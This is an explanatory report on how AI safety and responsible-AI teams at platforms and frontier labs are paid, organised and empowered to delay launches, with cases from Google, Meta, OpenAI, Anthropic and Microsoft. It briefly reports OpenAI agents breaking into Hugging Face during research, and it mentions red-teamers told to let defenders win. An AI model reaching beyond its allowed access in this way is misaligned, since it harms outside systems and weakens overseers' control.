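For another opening, on the safety of AI agents, OpenAI doesn't require earlier work on safety or alignment and welcomes people who have only recently become interested. Pinterest is stricter, requiring its responsible AI engineer to have a strong record in areas such as fairness and ethics. Two postings can't establish a general rule, but they are some evidence that not every safety researcher at a lab arrives with a long-held worry about superintelligence.

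### Pay

The table compares ten of the postings, with base salaries rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. Most of the jobs also come with shares in the company.

| Post | Harm or task named | Background and seniority | Base pay | Catastrophic risk mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, responsible AI engineer | Bias, unsafe generative AI | Master's or doctorate; 4+ years | $190,000–332,000 | No |
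| Pinterest, responsible AI data scientist | Policy breaches, bias, representational harms | Data science; 5+ years | $140,000–288,000 | No |
| Pinterest, trust and safety product manager | Self-harm, misinformation, body image | Product management; 7+ years | $165,000–339,000 | No |
| Spotify, policy and safety engineer | Content that breaks the rules | Machine learning; staff level | $227,000–325,000 | No |
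| Spotify, trust and safety specialist | Public reporting on moderation | Moderation, policy or reporting; 4+ years | $103,000–147,000 | No |
| LinkedIn, responsible AI engineer | Privacy loss, unfairness, made-up answers | AI engineering; staff level | $170,000–277,000 | Not in the team description |
| Anthropic, safeguards engineer | Misuse, unwanted model behaviour | Software engineering; 5–10+ years | $320,000–425,000 | No |
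| Anthropic biological harms analyst, on Inference Jobs | Biological harm | Enforcement analyst | $245,000–285,000 | Implied by the title |
| OpenAI, safety measurement product manager | Harm in OpenAI's products | Product management or related; 6+ years | $293,000–385,000 | No |
| OpenAI, misalignment researcher | Future AGI misalignment | Research | $295,000–445,000 | Yes |

The two product manager jobs are the most comparable, because the work and the experience are similar. The midpoint of OpenAI's pay range is $339,000, about 35% above Pinterest's. For engineers, Anthropic's midpoint is about 43% above that of Pinterest's responsible AI team. Inference Jobs lists an Anthropic job with the same title at up to $485,000, which would widen the gap.

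Location probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic expects its staff in an office at least a quarter of the time, and this job is in San Francisco or New York. Pinterest's engineer can live anywhere in the United States, so the pay range has to cover cheaper places too.

Seniority can affect pay more than the choice of employer does. In 2025, Pinterest offered up to about $480,000 for a *Principal Machine Learning Engineer, Trust & Safety* with at least ten years' experience, which is more than the top of the range for OpenAI's misalignment researcher. Other engineering salaries in the sample are much lower. Etsy offered $153,000 to $199,000 for a less senior engineer in 2025, and the range for LinkedIn's *Sr. Staff AI Engineer, GenAI Safety* ends at $315,000.

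Alignment research has the highest advertised pay in the sample. OpenAI advertises $295,000 to $500,000 for an alignment researcher, $250,000 to $445,000 for research on how to oversee models, and $460,000 to $555,000 for a technical lead in safety research. The minimum for the technical lead is higher than the maximum for most of the other jobs.

The pay gap may be widest for people who don't write software. Spotify's specialist would earn at most $147,000, while Anthropic's analysts start at $230,000 or more. The jobs differ, since the specialist prepares reports and the analysts deal with abuse, but an experienced moderator or policy writer still has a strong financial reason to apply to a lab.

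### How many people?

Headcounts are harder to compare than salaries because they cover different kinds of staff. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in groups as different as alignment and investigations, according to a figure reported during the court fight between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The job board that carries OpenAI's *Researcher* posting lists the company as having 5,001 to 10,000 employees, so safety staff would make up 2% to 4% of the company.

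An earlier figure is far smaller. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained that August. He was estimating the number of people working on one long-range problem, while the later figure of 200 includes people who work on today's products, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's safety staff has grown.

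Team names can also be misleading. OpenAI's mission alignment team, whose leader Altman announced in September 2024, was meant to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It was not the company's alignment research team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* gives its size as seven. Its members moved to other teams.

Platforms employ far more people to review content. In their first reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, in 2023, X reported about 2,300 moderators, TikTok about 6,100 and YouTube about 17,000. Many moderators in the industry work for contractors and are often paid much less than the engineers who build their tools.

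The gap between YouTube's 17,000 and OpenAI's 200 isn't evidence that YouTube takes safety more seriously, because the need for moderators rises with the amount of material. With ten times the traffic, the invented travel assistant would need about 230 reviewers instead of 23, but testing the model for weapons knowledge wouldn't require ten times as many researchers. It would be fairer to compare moderators with the people who review flagged conversations at a lab, including contractors, and researchers with researchers.

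### Chloé Bakalar, from Meta to OpenAI

Some people have worked at both consumer platforms and frontier labs. Dave Willner worked at Facebook and Airbnb before moving to OpenAI, and the Institute for Security and Technology lists a later fellowship at Stanford University on the governance of new technologies. Chloé Bakalar, who worked in ethics, made a similar move.

Chloé Bakalar is a political philosopher. Her academic work covers information technology, ethics and democratic citizenship, according to *Doing Good Well*, Princeton University's notice for a 2025 talk. She joined the responsible AI team at Meta, then called Facebook, in May 2019, according to Health Evolution's *Chloé Bakalar, PhD*. Ramesh (2026) reports in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* that she was Meta's chief ethicist from November 2021 to August 2025.

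At Meta, Bakalar worked inside the engineering team because she didn't want ethics to be only a research topic or a compliance check. There she shared the interests and incentives of the people making the decisions, as she explained at an event covered in The Swarthmore Phoenix's *AI and the Future of Humanity* (2026). This gave her a say while engineers were still building a product. But someone who shares a team's incentives has a reason to want the launch to go ahead, which could make it harder to oppose the engineers.

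She joined OpenAI's technical staff in August 2025 to lead its work on AI ethics. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* lists her main subjects as ethical ways to develop models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. She left in July 2026, and OpenAI made no announcement. A person familiar with the role told the newspaper that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced.

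OpenAI replied that ethics doesn't belong to one owner or team, and that several research teams deal with it as they build models. Bakalar had similarly told a conference that no single person should be an AI developer's "moral centre", but she held the job at the time. With nobody in that post, outsiders will find it harder to tell who is supposed to raise ethical objections.

Her reason for leaving is unknown, and she declined to comment. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her exit among a series of departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, including Johannes Heidecke's as head of safety systems. The timing alone doesn't show that they left for the same reason.

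Her views didn't fully match those of either kind of team. At the Swarthmore event in April 2026, she was less worried about AI killing everyone than about the "deterioration of parts of what we consider humanity". She compared this to the effect of satellite navigation, which is convenient but has made people lose the skill of finding their own way. But she also argued for slower development, to leave time to "check for scary stuff", and doubted that a superintelligent AI would be good at moral decisions. Many alignment researchers would agree with both points.

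### Andrea Vallone, from OpenAI to Anthropic

Andrea Vallone moved from one lab to another and may have started at a platform. The Org's profile *Andrea V*, which is probably hers, describes someone in model safety at OpenAI who was earlier a policy manager for integrity at Facebook and has a degree in English and psychology.

Vallone spent three years at OpenAI and founded its model policy team. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* credits her with helping to develop training methods such as rule-based rewards. In this method, staff write rules for what a good answer should and shouldn't do, software scores the model's answers against them, and the scores become part of the training reward. Content policy writers can therefore apply their skills directly to machine learning.

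In her last year at OpenAI, Vallone led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who seem emotionally dependent on it or show early signs of mental distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that several families had sued after relatives took their own lives following conversations with chatbots. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported in late 2025 that Vallone would leave at the end of the year.

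By mid-January 2026 she had joined Anthropic, where she reports to Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Anthropic placed her in alignment rather than Safeguards, even though trust and safety teams have faced the question of how to treat a user in distress for years.

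## To whom do the teams report, and can they stop a launch?

When Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team, Jan Leike became her manager. A reporting line determines who sets an employee's priorities, judges their work and argues for their budget, but the employee can stop a product only with a decision right, the formal power to approve, delay or block a launch. A team can report directly to the chief executive and still only give advice, while a reviewer in a distant compliance office may have to approve every launch.

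Suppose a reviewer at the invented travel company finds, two days before launch, that the booking assistant gives Portuguese-speaking customers the wrong cancellation terms. If she reports to the head of product, she probably heard about the assistant months ago and knows which engineer can fix it, but her manager has promised the launch date to the chief executive. If she reports to the company's chief lawyer, a delay won't make anyone above her look bad, but she may have seen the assistant for the first time that week. In either department, if the launch doesn't need her signature, she writes a memo and the head of product decides. If it does, someone more senior has to overrule her to launch without it, and take responsibility for that decision.

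### Where the teams sit

Platforms usually put these teams in engineering, product, legal or policy.

Teams in the engineering department have the closest view of the product. Pinterest's responsible AI engineers work there, as Chloé Bakalar did at Meta. Staff there can fix a biased ranking model themselves instead of asking another department. But they depend on a manager whose growth targets conflict with any fix that makes people use the app less. The product department has much the same drawback, though reviewers there learn earlier what the company plans to build.

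Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI developed within the company's legal and corporate affairs department. Lawyers are under less pressure to launch because their bonuses don't usually depend on shipping a feature. Executives also tend to listen to them because they know what a lawsuit costs. But lawyers think first about liability, and a chatbot that makes lonely people lonelier may not break any law. Lawyers can also be slow, especially if product teams consult them only about finished products.

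A policy department deals with governments, journalists and campaigners, so it often hears early which products will cause trouble. Its staff also have to defend those products in public. If a researcher there finds that the company's chatbot harms teenagers, her own colleagues may have to explain that finding to a parliamentary committee.

Labs generally keep alignment teams in research because alignment researchers need unfinished models, a lot of computing power and colleagues who remember how the last training run went, none of which a legal department has. However, the executive above them is usually also responsible for making the models more capable, so the two kinds of work compete for resources. OpenAI tried to settle that competition in advance by promising 20% of its computing power to Superalignment.

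Testing for dangerous capabilities is easier to separate from research, because testers need access to the model but don't need to help build it. Either an officer who reports to the chief executive or a committee of the board can oversee this work. An officer can act within hours. Directors are more independent, but they meet only occasionally and rely on management for most of their information.

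### Google moves its reviewers

Google has tried several of these arrangements. Nextgov's *Google Created a 'Responsible Innovation Team'* (2018) reported that the company set up a formal review of its AI work that year, with three decision-making groups. A Responsible Innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts gave technical advice, and a council of executives took the hardest cases. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, had previously led user research in trust and safety, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. She hired specialists in ethics, human rights and racial justice.

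Google's AI ethics researchers worked separately. In February 2021, less than three months after Timnit Gebru's disputed exit, Google put its responsible AI efforts under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilise the groups.

In 2022 Google moved Responsible Innovation into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the global affairs division. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) presented the move as a sign of maturity and a way to centralise governance across all the company's products. That year the team carried out hundreds of ethics reviews for research projects and products, including Search, YouTube and Ads. Reviewers could approve a launch, approve it with recommendations or ask for a broader rework, and most projects could launch if the product team applied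 the recommendations.

Many of these reviews began when a product team requested one through an internal website. This works well when product teams are conscientious, but reviewers who wait for requests may never see the projects that would worry them most.

Early in 2024 Gennai left suddenly, and 90% of her team moved to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The reviewers stayed in global affairs but moved from an office that checks on other departments to one that mostly enforces rules on users, and some employees questioned whether Google would keep to its principles.

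That April the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a wider plan in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*. Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where the company was putting more money into testing AI. This was a sensible division of labour, because people who studied models would work beside those who built them, and people who reviewed products would work beside those who handled product abuse.

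In August 2026 Google decided to move another team, of about 90 people, from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) credits the news to Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the internal email. The team is unusual in directly combining tests of Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with research on the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

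Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes two objections from members of the team. They feared that their research would become less independent. They also expected to see less of the work of the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and therefore miss the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

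Google now wanted responsibility researchers close to other responsibility staff, nearly the opposite of its argument in 2024, when Pichai wanted them close to the models. Both are useful, but closeness to other responsibility staff is easier to maintain across departments, because reviewers can meet every week and compare notes. A tester who has lost touch with the Gemini engineers may not know that a new capability exists, and so can't ask to test it.

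The objection about independence is harder to assess. The testers would now share a division with lobbyists, and a lobbyist arguing against strict regulation would not welcome a finding that Google's newest model helps people make weapons. But the testers were under pressure at DeepMind too. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several senior researchers had left for rival labs. Some of DeepMind's safety staff may also have already worked under a policy executive. Stanford University's undated biography *Tom Lue* describes him as a DeepMind vice-president who oversees legal affairs, public policy and "frontier AI safety & governance teams".

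That month, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also handed the running of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, so the responsibility team would have had a new boss even if it had stayed. Hassabis was to keep working on long-term strategy and advise the new leadership, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move would take place in early September. The press accounts date from late August, so they are evidence of Google's plan but don't establish that the transfer happened on time or in full. Exactly who stayed is also uncertain. An unsigned summary, Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, lists safety teams for model behaviour, privacy and security as remaining in DeepMind, and adds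 that the responsibility team would keep its access to the lab's computing resources. This is weak evidence, but it fits the staff's requests to join research teams that weren't moving. If it is right, alignment research probably stayed in the lab that builds the models, while weapons testing moved out.

### Who decides at four companies

Google announced a change in the team's reporting line, but not in who approves a model. A Launch Review forum at DeepMind does that, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February. Applications built on the models go through central risk reviews and several forums of their own. The company describes these reviews as systematic and part of its launch infrastructure, which sounds firmer than the requests of 2022. Google's AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, only makes recommendations.

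So the forum could keep all its power and still make worse decisions if the people who test for weapons risks learn less about the models that need its approval.

The table compares formal powers at Google and three other companies. Each board can in principle replace its chief executive, so the last column lists a specific safety power where one exists.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
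|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, including its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Safety teams, with comments from other staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together, under the 2024 policy | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its members |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and responsibility teams; AGI Futures Council on long-term questions | Launch Review forum, for models | Senior management and Alphabet's board, through their ordinary authority |
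| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI and the staff who test models | Executive officers or their delegates, for the most capable models | Chief executive and board, through their ordinary authority |

At OpenAI, a panel of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group examines test results and recommends which protections a model needs under the 2025 Preparedness Framework. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company and agreed to terms that let the board's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets the framework's requirements.

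This power is strong on paper but could be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do, and reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute wasn't about a particular launch, but a director considering blocking an important model would have good reason to remember it.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged together whether a model's protections were adequate. If they decided that they were, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. That month, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder is harder to ignore than an ordinary compliance manager, which gave the post more power, but Kaplan also had a large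 personal stake in the company's success.

Anthropic created the trust to keep some control away from investors. Its trustees hold no shares in the company, and they elect a majority of the directors. They don't vote on model releases. If they thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. This process could change the company's direction over months, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch that is days away.

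A written rule can matter more than a seat on a committee. While Anthropic was committed to pausing if its protections fell short, a safety team only had to show that they had fallen short. Since the company softened that commitment in February 2026, the team also has to persuade the people in charge that a pause is worthwhile. Those people hear other arguments too. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a report by The Information that some investors wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

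Microsoft has separate procedures for products and frontier models. Its framework for frontier models, published in 2025, requires staff to send the executive officers in charge of AI governance a written case for deployment that covers test results, protections, and how the benefits compare with the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates accept or reject it. Management therefore makes the final decision, as at OpenAI, but Microsoft has no board committee with a stated power to halt a release.

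In an earlier case, Microsoft bypassed the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI without having to overrule it. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing, on a small number of users in India, before the board had reviewed the test. A formal veto is only useful if engineers can't launch without approval, which is an argument for building approval into the software that releases a product, as Google now appears to do for its applications.

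### OpenAI slows down, August 2026

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a better test of a lab's rules than most releases, because following the rules delayed the company's most advanced model. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking, within a day of reaching that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the news first, but OpenAI had supplied it, so the article doesn't independently confirm what happened inside the company.

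The Preparedness Framework gave OpenAI's safety staff a written reason to pause any work on Astra that lacked strong enough protections. The company had already gone further after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the blocked work case by case to decide what could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held its largest planned training run for longer, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

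OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, while still holding back some smaller experiments. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The delay was short compared with the years it can take to approve a medicine, but considerable for a company whose rivals release new models every few months.

It is harder to tell who made the decision. In its three statements, OpenAI uses "we" throughout and does not mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, a decision by Altman or a review by the board's committee. OpenAI may have followed its written procedure exactly. The executives and the safety staff may also have agreed from the start, since the company had just caused an embarrassing security incident and had commercial and legal reasons to be careful.

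If everyone agreed, the episode is good evidence that OpenAI will make a real sacrifice to follow its framework, but much weaker evidence of what the advisers can do when the chief executive wants to go ahead. To judge that, an outsider would need to see a case in which the Safety Advisory Group recommended a delay and Altman disagreed, and OpenAI hasn't published one.

The August statements give some staff a clear power to stop work. The safety, security and research teams must themselves pause activity after the most serious monitoring alerts, and they don't have to prove that something has gone wrong. At a product launch, however, a reviewer with a vague but serious worry usually has to find evidence for it before the launch date.

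### When platform reviewers say no

Google's 2022 report describes reviewers holding back an AI product. The company had built two models, Imagen and Parti, that made pictures from written descriptions. Its AI Principles reviewers saw that letting the models generate people freely could lead to deepfakes, pornography and demeaning stereotypes, so Google blocked both from generating people, even in employee tests.

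Those employees were disappointed, particularly because competitors' models could draw people. To find a compromise, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial faces and checked whether existing software could pick out the ones that looked like photographs. The software worked well enough for Google to relax the ban and allow people in the images, as long as no face was photorealistic.

The filter didn't solve the problem of stereotypes. In early assessments, Imagen tended to generate images of people with lighter skin, and its images of professions tended to fit Western ideas about gender. Google decided not to release Imagen to the public without further protections.

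Google credits the reviewers with identifying the dangers and its Responsible Innovation team with guidance on release, but doesn't say who made the final decision. Google also had relatively little to lose by withholding Imagen, because the model was a research project and the company was not yet under heavy pressure to sell image generation. The case shows that a responsible AI review can change a model and contribute to a decision not to release it, but not that the reviewers could have stopped a product that senior executives badly wanted.

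LaMDA, Google's language model for conversation, had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by the end of 2022. After ChatGPT became popular, Google hurried to release Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Gennai removed the reviewers' recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers.

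Gennai disputed part of this. She told the newspaper she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks for executives to consider. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether it went ahead. Google released Bard in March 2023 as a limited experiment and said the internal debate was the reason for the limits.

Even by Gennai's account, then, the two reviewers had no authority to decide whether Bard launched, even though they worked in the compliance office at the time and were about as independent of the product teams as Google's reviewers have ever been.

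## What makes a company listen to each team?

The two Google reviewers who opposed Bard couldn't stop it themselves, so they had to convince people who could. Most responsible AI staff are in the same position, and researchers have been interviewing them about it since 2019. The interviews suggest that platforms listen when a problem threatens revenue, reputation or legal compliance. Labs face these pressures too, but they also depend on a small number of researchers who can leave for a rival and tell the public why.

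### Who took part in the interviews

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the earliest interviews, from late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) and *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) report interviews with people at technology companies a few years later. These three studies are now partly historical, because chatbots had barely reached consumer products at the time of the interviews. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) covers a newer job, red-teaming generative AI. All four studies used semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher starts from prepared questions and follows up on the answers.

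| Study | Interviews | Who took part | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, late 2019 | Staff at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States | Found participants partly through other participants; only 2 worked at companies that sell solely to consumers |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, published in 2023 | Mostly current or former AI ethics workers | Contacted more than 150 people; many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements |
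| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, February to July 2023 | Engineers, managers and researchers at 8 companies, half of them at social media companies | United States only; no legal or policy staff |
| Ren and colleagues | 17, published in 2025 | Red-teamers and people in related jobs, all in China | More than half had under a year's experience; several worked at universities |

Most of these people were describing their own struggles, and the researchers rarely heard the product managers' side. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

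*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the best newer source, reviews 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Because this is a count of papers, many of them based on similar interviewees, it doesn't show what share of companies neglect the work. Only two of the reviewed studies report controlled experiments, so there is very little evidence about which way of persuading a company works best, although there is plenty about what frustrates the staff.

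### Persuasion without authority

Responsible AI specialists at platforms often have to find their own work. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team had managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to look for products to work on. Some product teams kept their release dates secret. Another specialist had to write software to collect a product's answers from the outside because the product team hadn't provided a proper way to test it.

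Product teams will often accept a measurement because it requires little of them. A fix may delay the launch or remove a feature, and then the product manager decides whether to make it. Before one important launch, an applied scientist was told that there were three months left and that it didn't matter what the ethics team found. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, which suggests that reviewers can have little influence even when the review process is formal.

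Specialists therefore rely on tact. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a product team and made sure that person was in the room. Most product teams were friendly, but that didn't help much when a recommendation threatened the launch date. A director who didn't work on ethics said he had never needed the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his company's algorithms for racial bias.

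Company targets make it harder to argue for limiting a harmful feature. An intern at a company that depended on engagement, meaning the time and attention people give a service, had to help show that the company would lose more money by leaving such a feature alone than by limiting it, but he never saw evidence that strong. The gain from a feature appears on a dashboard within weeks, while the harm may come later or fall on people who aren't customers. A specialist who prevents the harm has no result to show on the dashboard.

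Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that work despite all this:

- The law requires it. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives.
- It makes the product better. A chatbot that invents answers is a poor product, whatever anyone thinks about ethics.
- There is a crisis. During elections, unrest or a scandal, ethics teams can change products quickly, and some of these changes last.

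Each argument leaves out some problems. One team that moved to legal compliance had less time for its earlier work on explaining how its systems reach decisions. An engineer who wanted to improve local civic content met resistance because so few people saw it. A manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk and fixing it hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done. The study's title, *Minimum Viable Ethics*, refers to the narrow set of problems that teams can still work on.

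At the invented travel company, the reviewer could probably persuade the company to correct the wrong cancellation terms for Portuguese-speaking customers, because the mistake costs customers money, may break consumer law, and makes the assistant worse. She would have a harder time persuading it to act if the assistant encouraged lonely travellers to chat for hours, because that would raise the company's engagement figures.

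Ren and colleagues found similar pressures on red-teamers. Eleven participants said testing began only after the software was finished, when a serious fault is expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted that they should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. When another group got into the systems behind a weather-prediction product, furious leaders ordered them to stop.

An engineer at an online shopping company in China told the researchers that the company didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least". The engineer said that being the safest would make the service worse for customers. One engineer can't speak for the industry, but the reasoning applies wherever regulators have time to pursue only the worst offender.

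Deng and colleagues found that studies since 2023 describe more routine testing, more required reviews and more specialised jobs. Some staff have documentation among their performance targets. Required reviews help because product managers can plan for them, whereas an unexpected objection a week before launch looks like sabotage. Microsoft could not carry out 2,500 product reviews a year if specialists had to ask for each one as a favour.

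### Growth targets at Facebook

A company's targets can narrow a team's job before anyone has to reject its advice. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Karen Hao's 2021 article for MIT Technology Review, describes such a case. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data, Facebook asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the former head of its applied machine-learning group, to study how its algorithms affected society. This work grew into the company's Responsible AI team.

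Hao found that Facebook's responsible AI team concentrated on bias between groups of users rather than on misinformation and polarisation. Both were obvious subjects for such a team, since Facebook's algorithms chose which posts billions of people saw.

Hao attributes this choice to Facebook's pursuit of growth. Engineers tested a new ranking model on a small share of users and dropped it if engagement fell too much. A former researcher told Hao that people who engaged with melancholy posts could end up seeing more and more negative ones. The researcher's team proposed that the ranking models stop maximising engagement for these people, but leaders hesitated. Pay and performance reviews depended on completing projects, so employees learned to drop ideas that met this kind of resistance.

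Work on bias was easier for Facebook to accept because it threatened engagement less and helped the company prepare for laws against discrimination by algorithms. It was also worth doing, since a biased advertising system can keep people from seeing ads for jobs or homes. But an algorithm can treat every group equally and still make all of them angrier, so work on bias couldn't answer the question Facebook had started with.

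Hao relied partly on former employees, who may be more critical than those who stayed. Facebook also had other teams working on misinformation, but the testing procedure would have weakened any of these teams, because proposals that lowered engagement failed the company's test.

### Advertisers, the press, lawsuits and regulators

Advertisers can hurt a platform's revenue directly, but they have less power when a platform has many of them. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech. Facebook tightened some of its rules, including those on hateful advertising. Its revenue in the quarter that included the boycott still rose 22% from a year earlier, because millions of smaller businesses kept advertising. A platform that depends on a few hundred big brands is more vulnerable, though it can fight back. In August 2024, X sued the federation behind an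 advertisers' alliance on harmful content, and the federation closed the alliance within days.

Companies respond faster to press coverage. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published Facebook's internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and within two weeks the company paused its plans for a children's version of the app. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had used the fear of bad press well before then, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out about a problem. Eleven of the 26 were doing responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, so this fear may have been their strongest leverage.

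Lawsuits over children's safety bring bad publicity and the risk of damages. In October 2023 about 40 US states sued Meta, accusing it of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked. A year later the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. The company added protections for teenagers, and in late 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. Regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the company, so the lawsuit alone doesn't explain these changes.

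Litigation can also make research riskier for a company. If an employee writes that a feature harms teenagers, a court may later treat this as proof that executives knew. The legal department could push to fix the feature, or it could discourage further studies.

Regulation is more predictable. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to society, reduce them and pay for independent audits. They need a compliance department separate from their operations, whose head reports directly to the company's management body. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The act has required services to protect users from illegal content since March 2025, and to protect children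 from other harmful material, such as content that encourages self-harm, since July 2025.

The reviewer can compare a possible fine with the cost of a delay. Suppose the travel company has a turnover of €1 billion, which makes its maximum fine under the EU law €60 million. The reviewer finds that its new software removes hosts' listings without giving the reasons the law requires, and that delaying the launch to fix this would cost €600,000. If launching with the fault would raise the chance of the maximum fine by one percentage point, the expected fine would rise by €600,000, the same as the cost of the delay. Fines are usually below the maximum. The European Commission issued its first fine under this law, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

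Laws can influence companies before regulators enforce them. Deng and colleagues found that companies often write policies and hire staff because they expect a law. But Ahlawat and colleagues, citing the history of privacy law, warn that vague rules let companies decide what compliance means. A company may then produce good paperwork without changing its product.

### What moves a lab

Researchers have learned much less about the labs from interviews. Deng and colleagues call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because findings from established technology companies may not apply there. Most of what outsiders know about safety staff's influence comes from company statements, leaks and former employees. Those who left in protest aren't a representative sample of staff, and satisfied employees rarely write publicly about their experience.

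*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is one of the few interview studies to include staff at frontier labs. The interviews were about AI that could automate AI research, which all the lab employees said they regularly discussed at work. One was impressed that leaders "are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". But the lab employees also described a rush to develop more capable models and huge commercial incentives. A safety researcher at a lab may therefore find it easier than a platform employee would to raise an alarming subject, but still find it hard to slow development.

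A lab's stated mission helps explain the openness. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI expressed concern in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A safety researcher can quote this to an executive, while an ethics specialist at a shopping site has no founding promise to slow down. But executives who believe their lab is more careful than its rivals can also use the mission to argue that staying ahead is itself a safety measure. Anthropic argued much the same when it stopped promising to pause on its own.

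Competition makes that argument much stronger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this mathematically. A lab that develops faster has a better chance of winning a valuable prize, while the danger from faster development falls on everyone. Each lab therefore moves faster than it would if the labs set their pace together. An agreement to audit their safety work could lower the risk, but it wouldn't slow them down, because each lab would still gain just as much from speeding up. If every lab published its findings immediately, nobody could keep a lead, and the labs would slow to the pace they would have set together.

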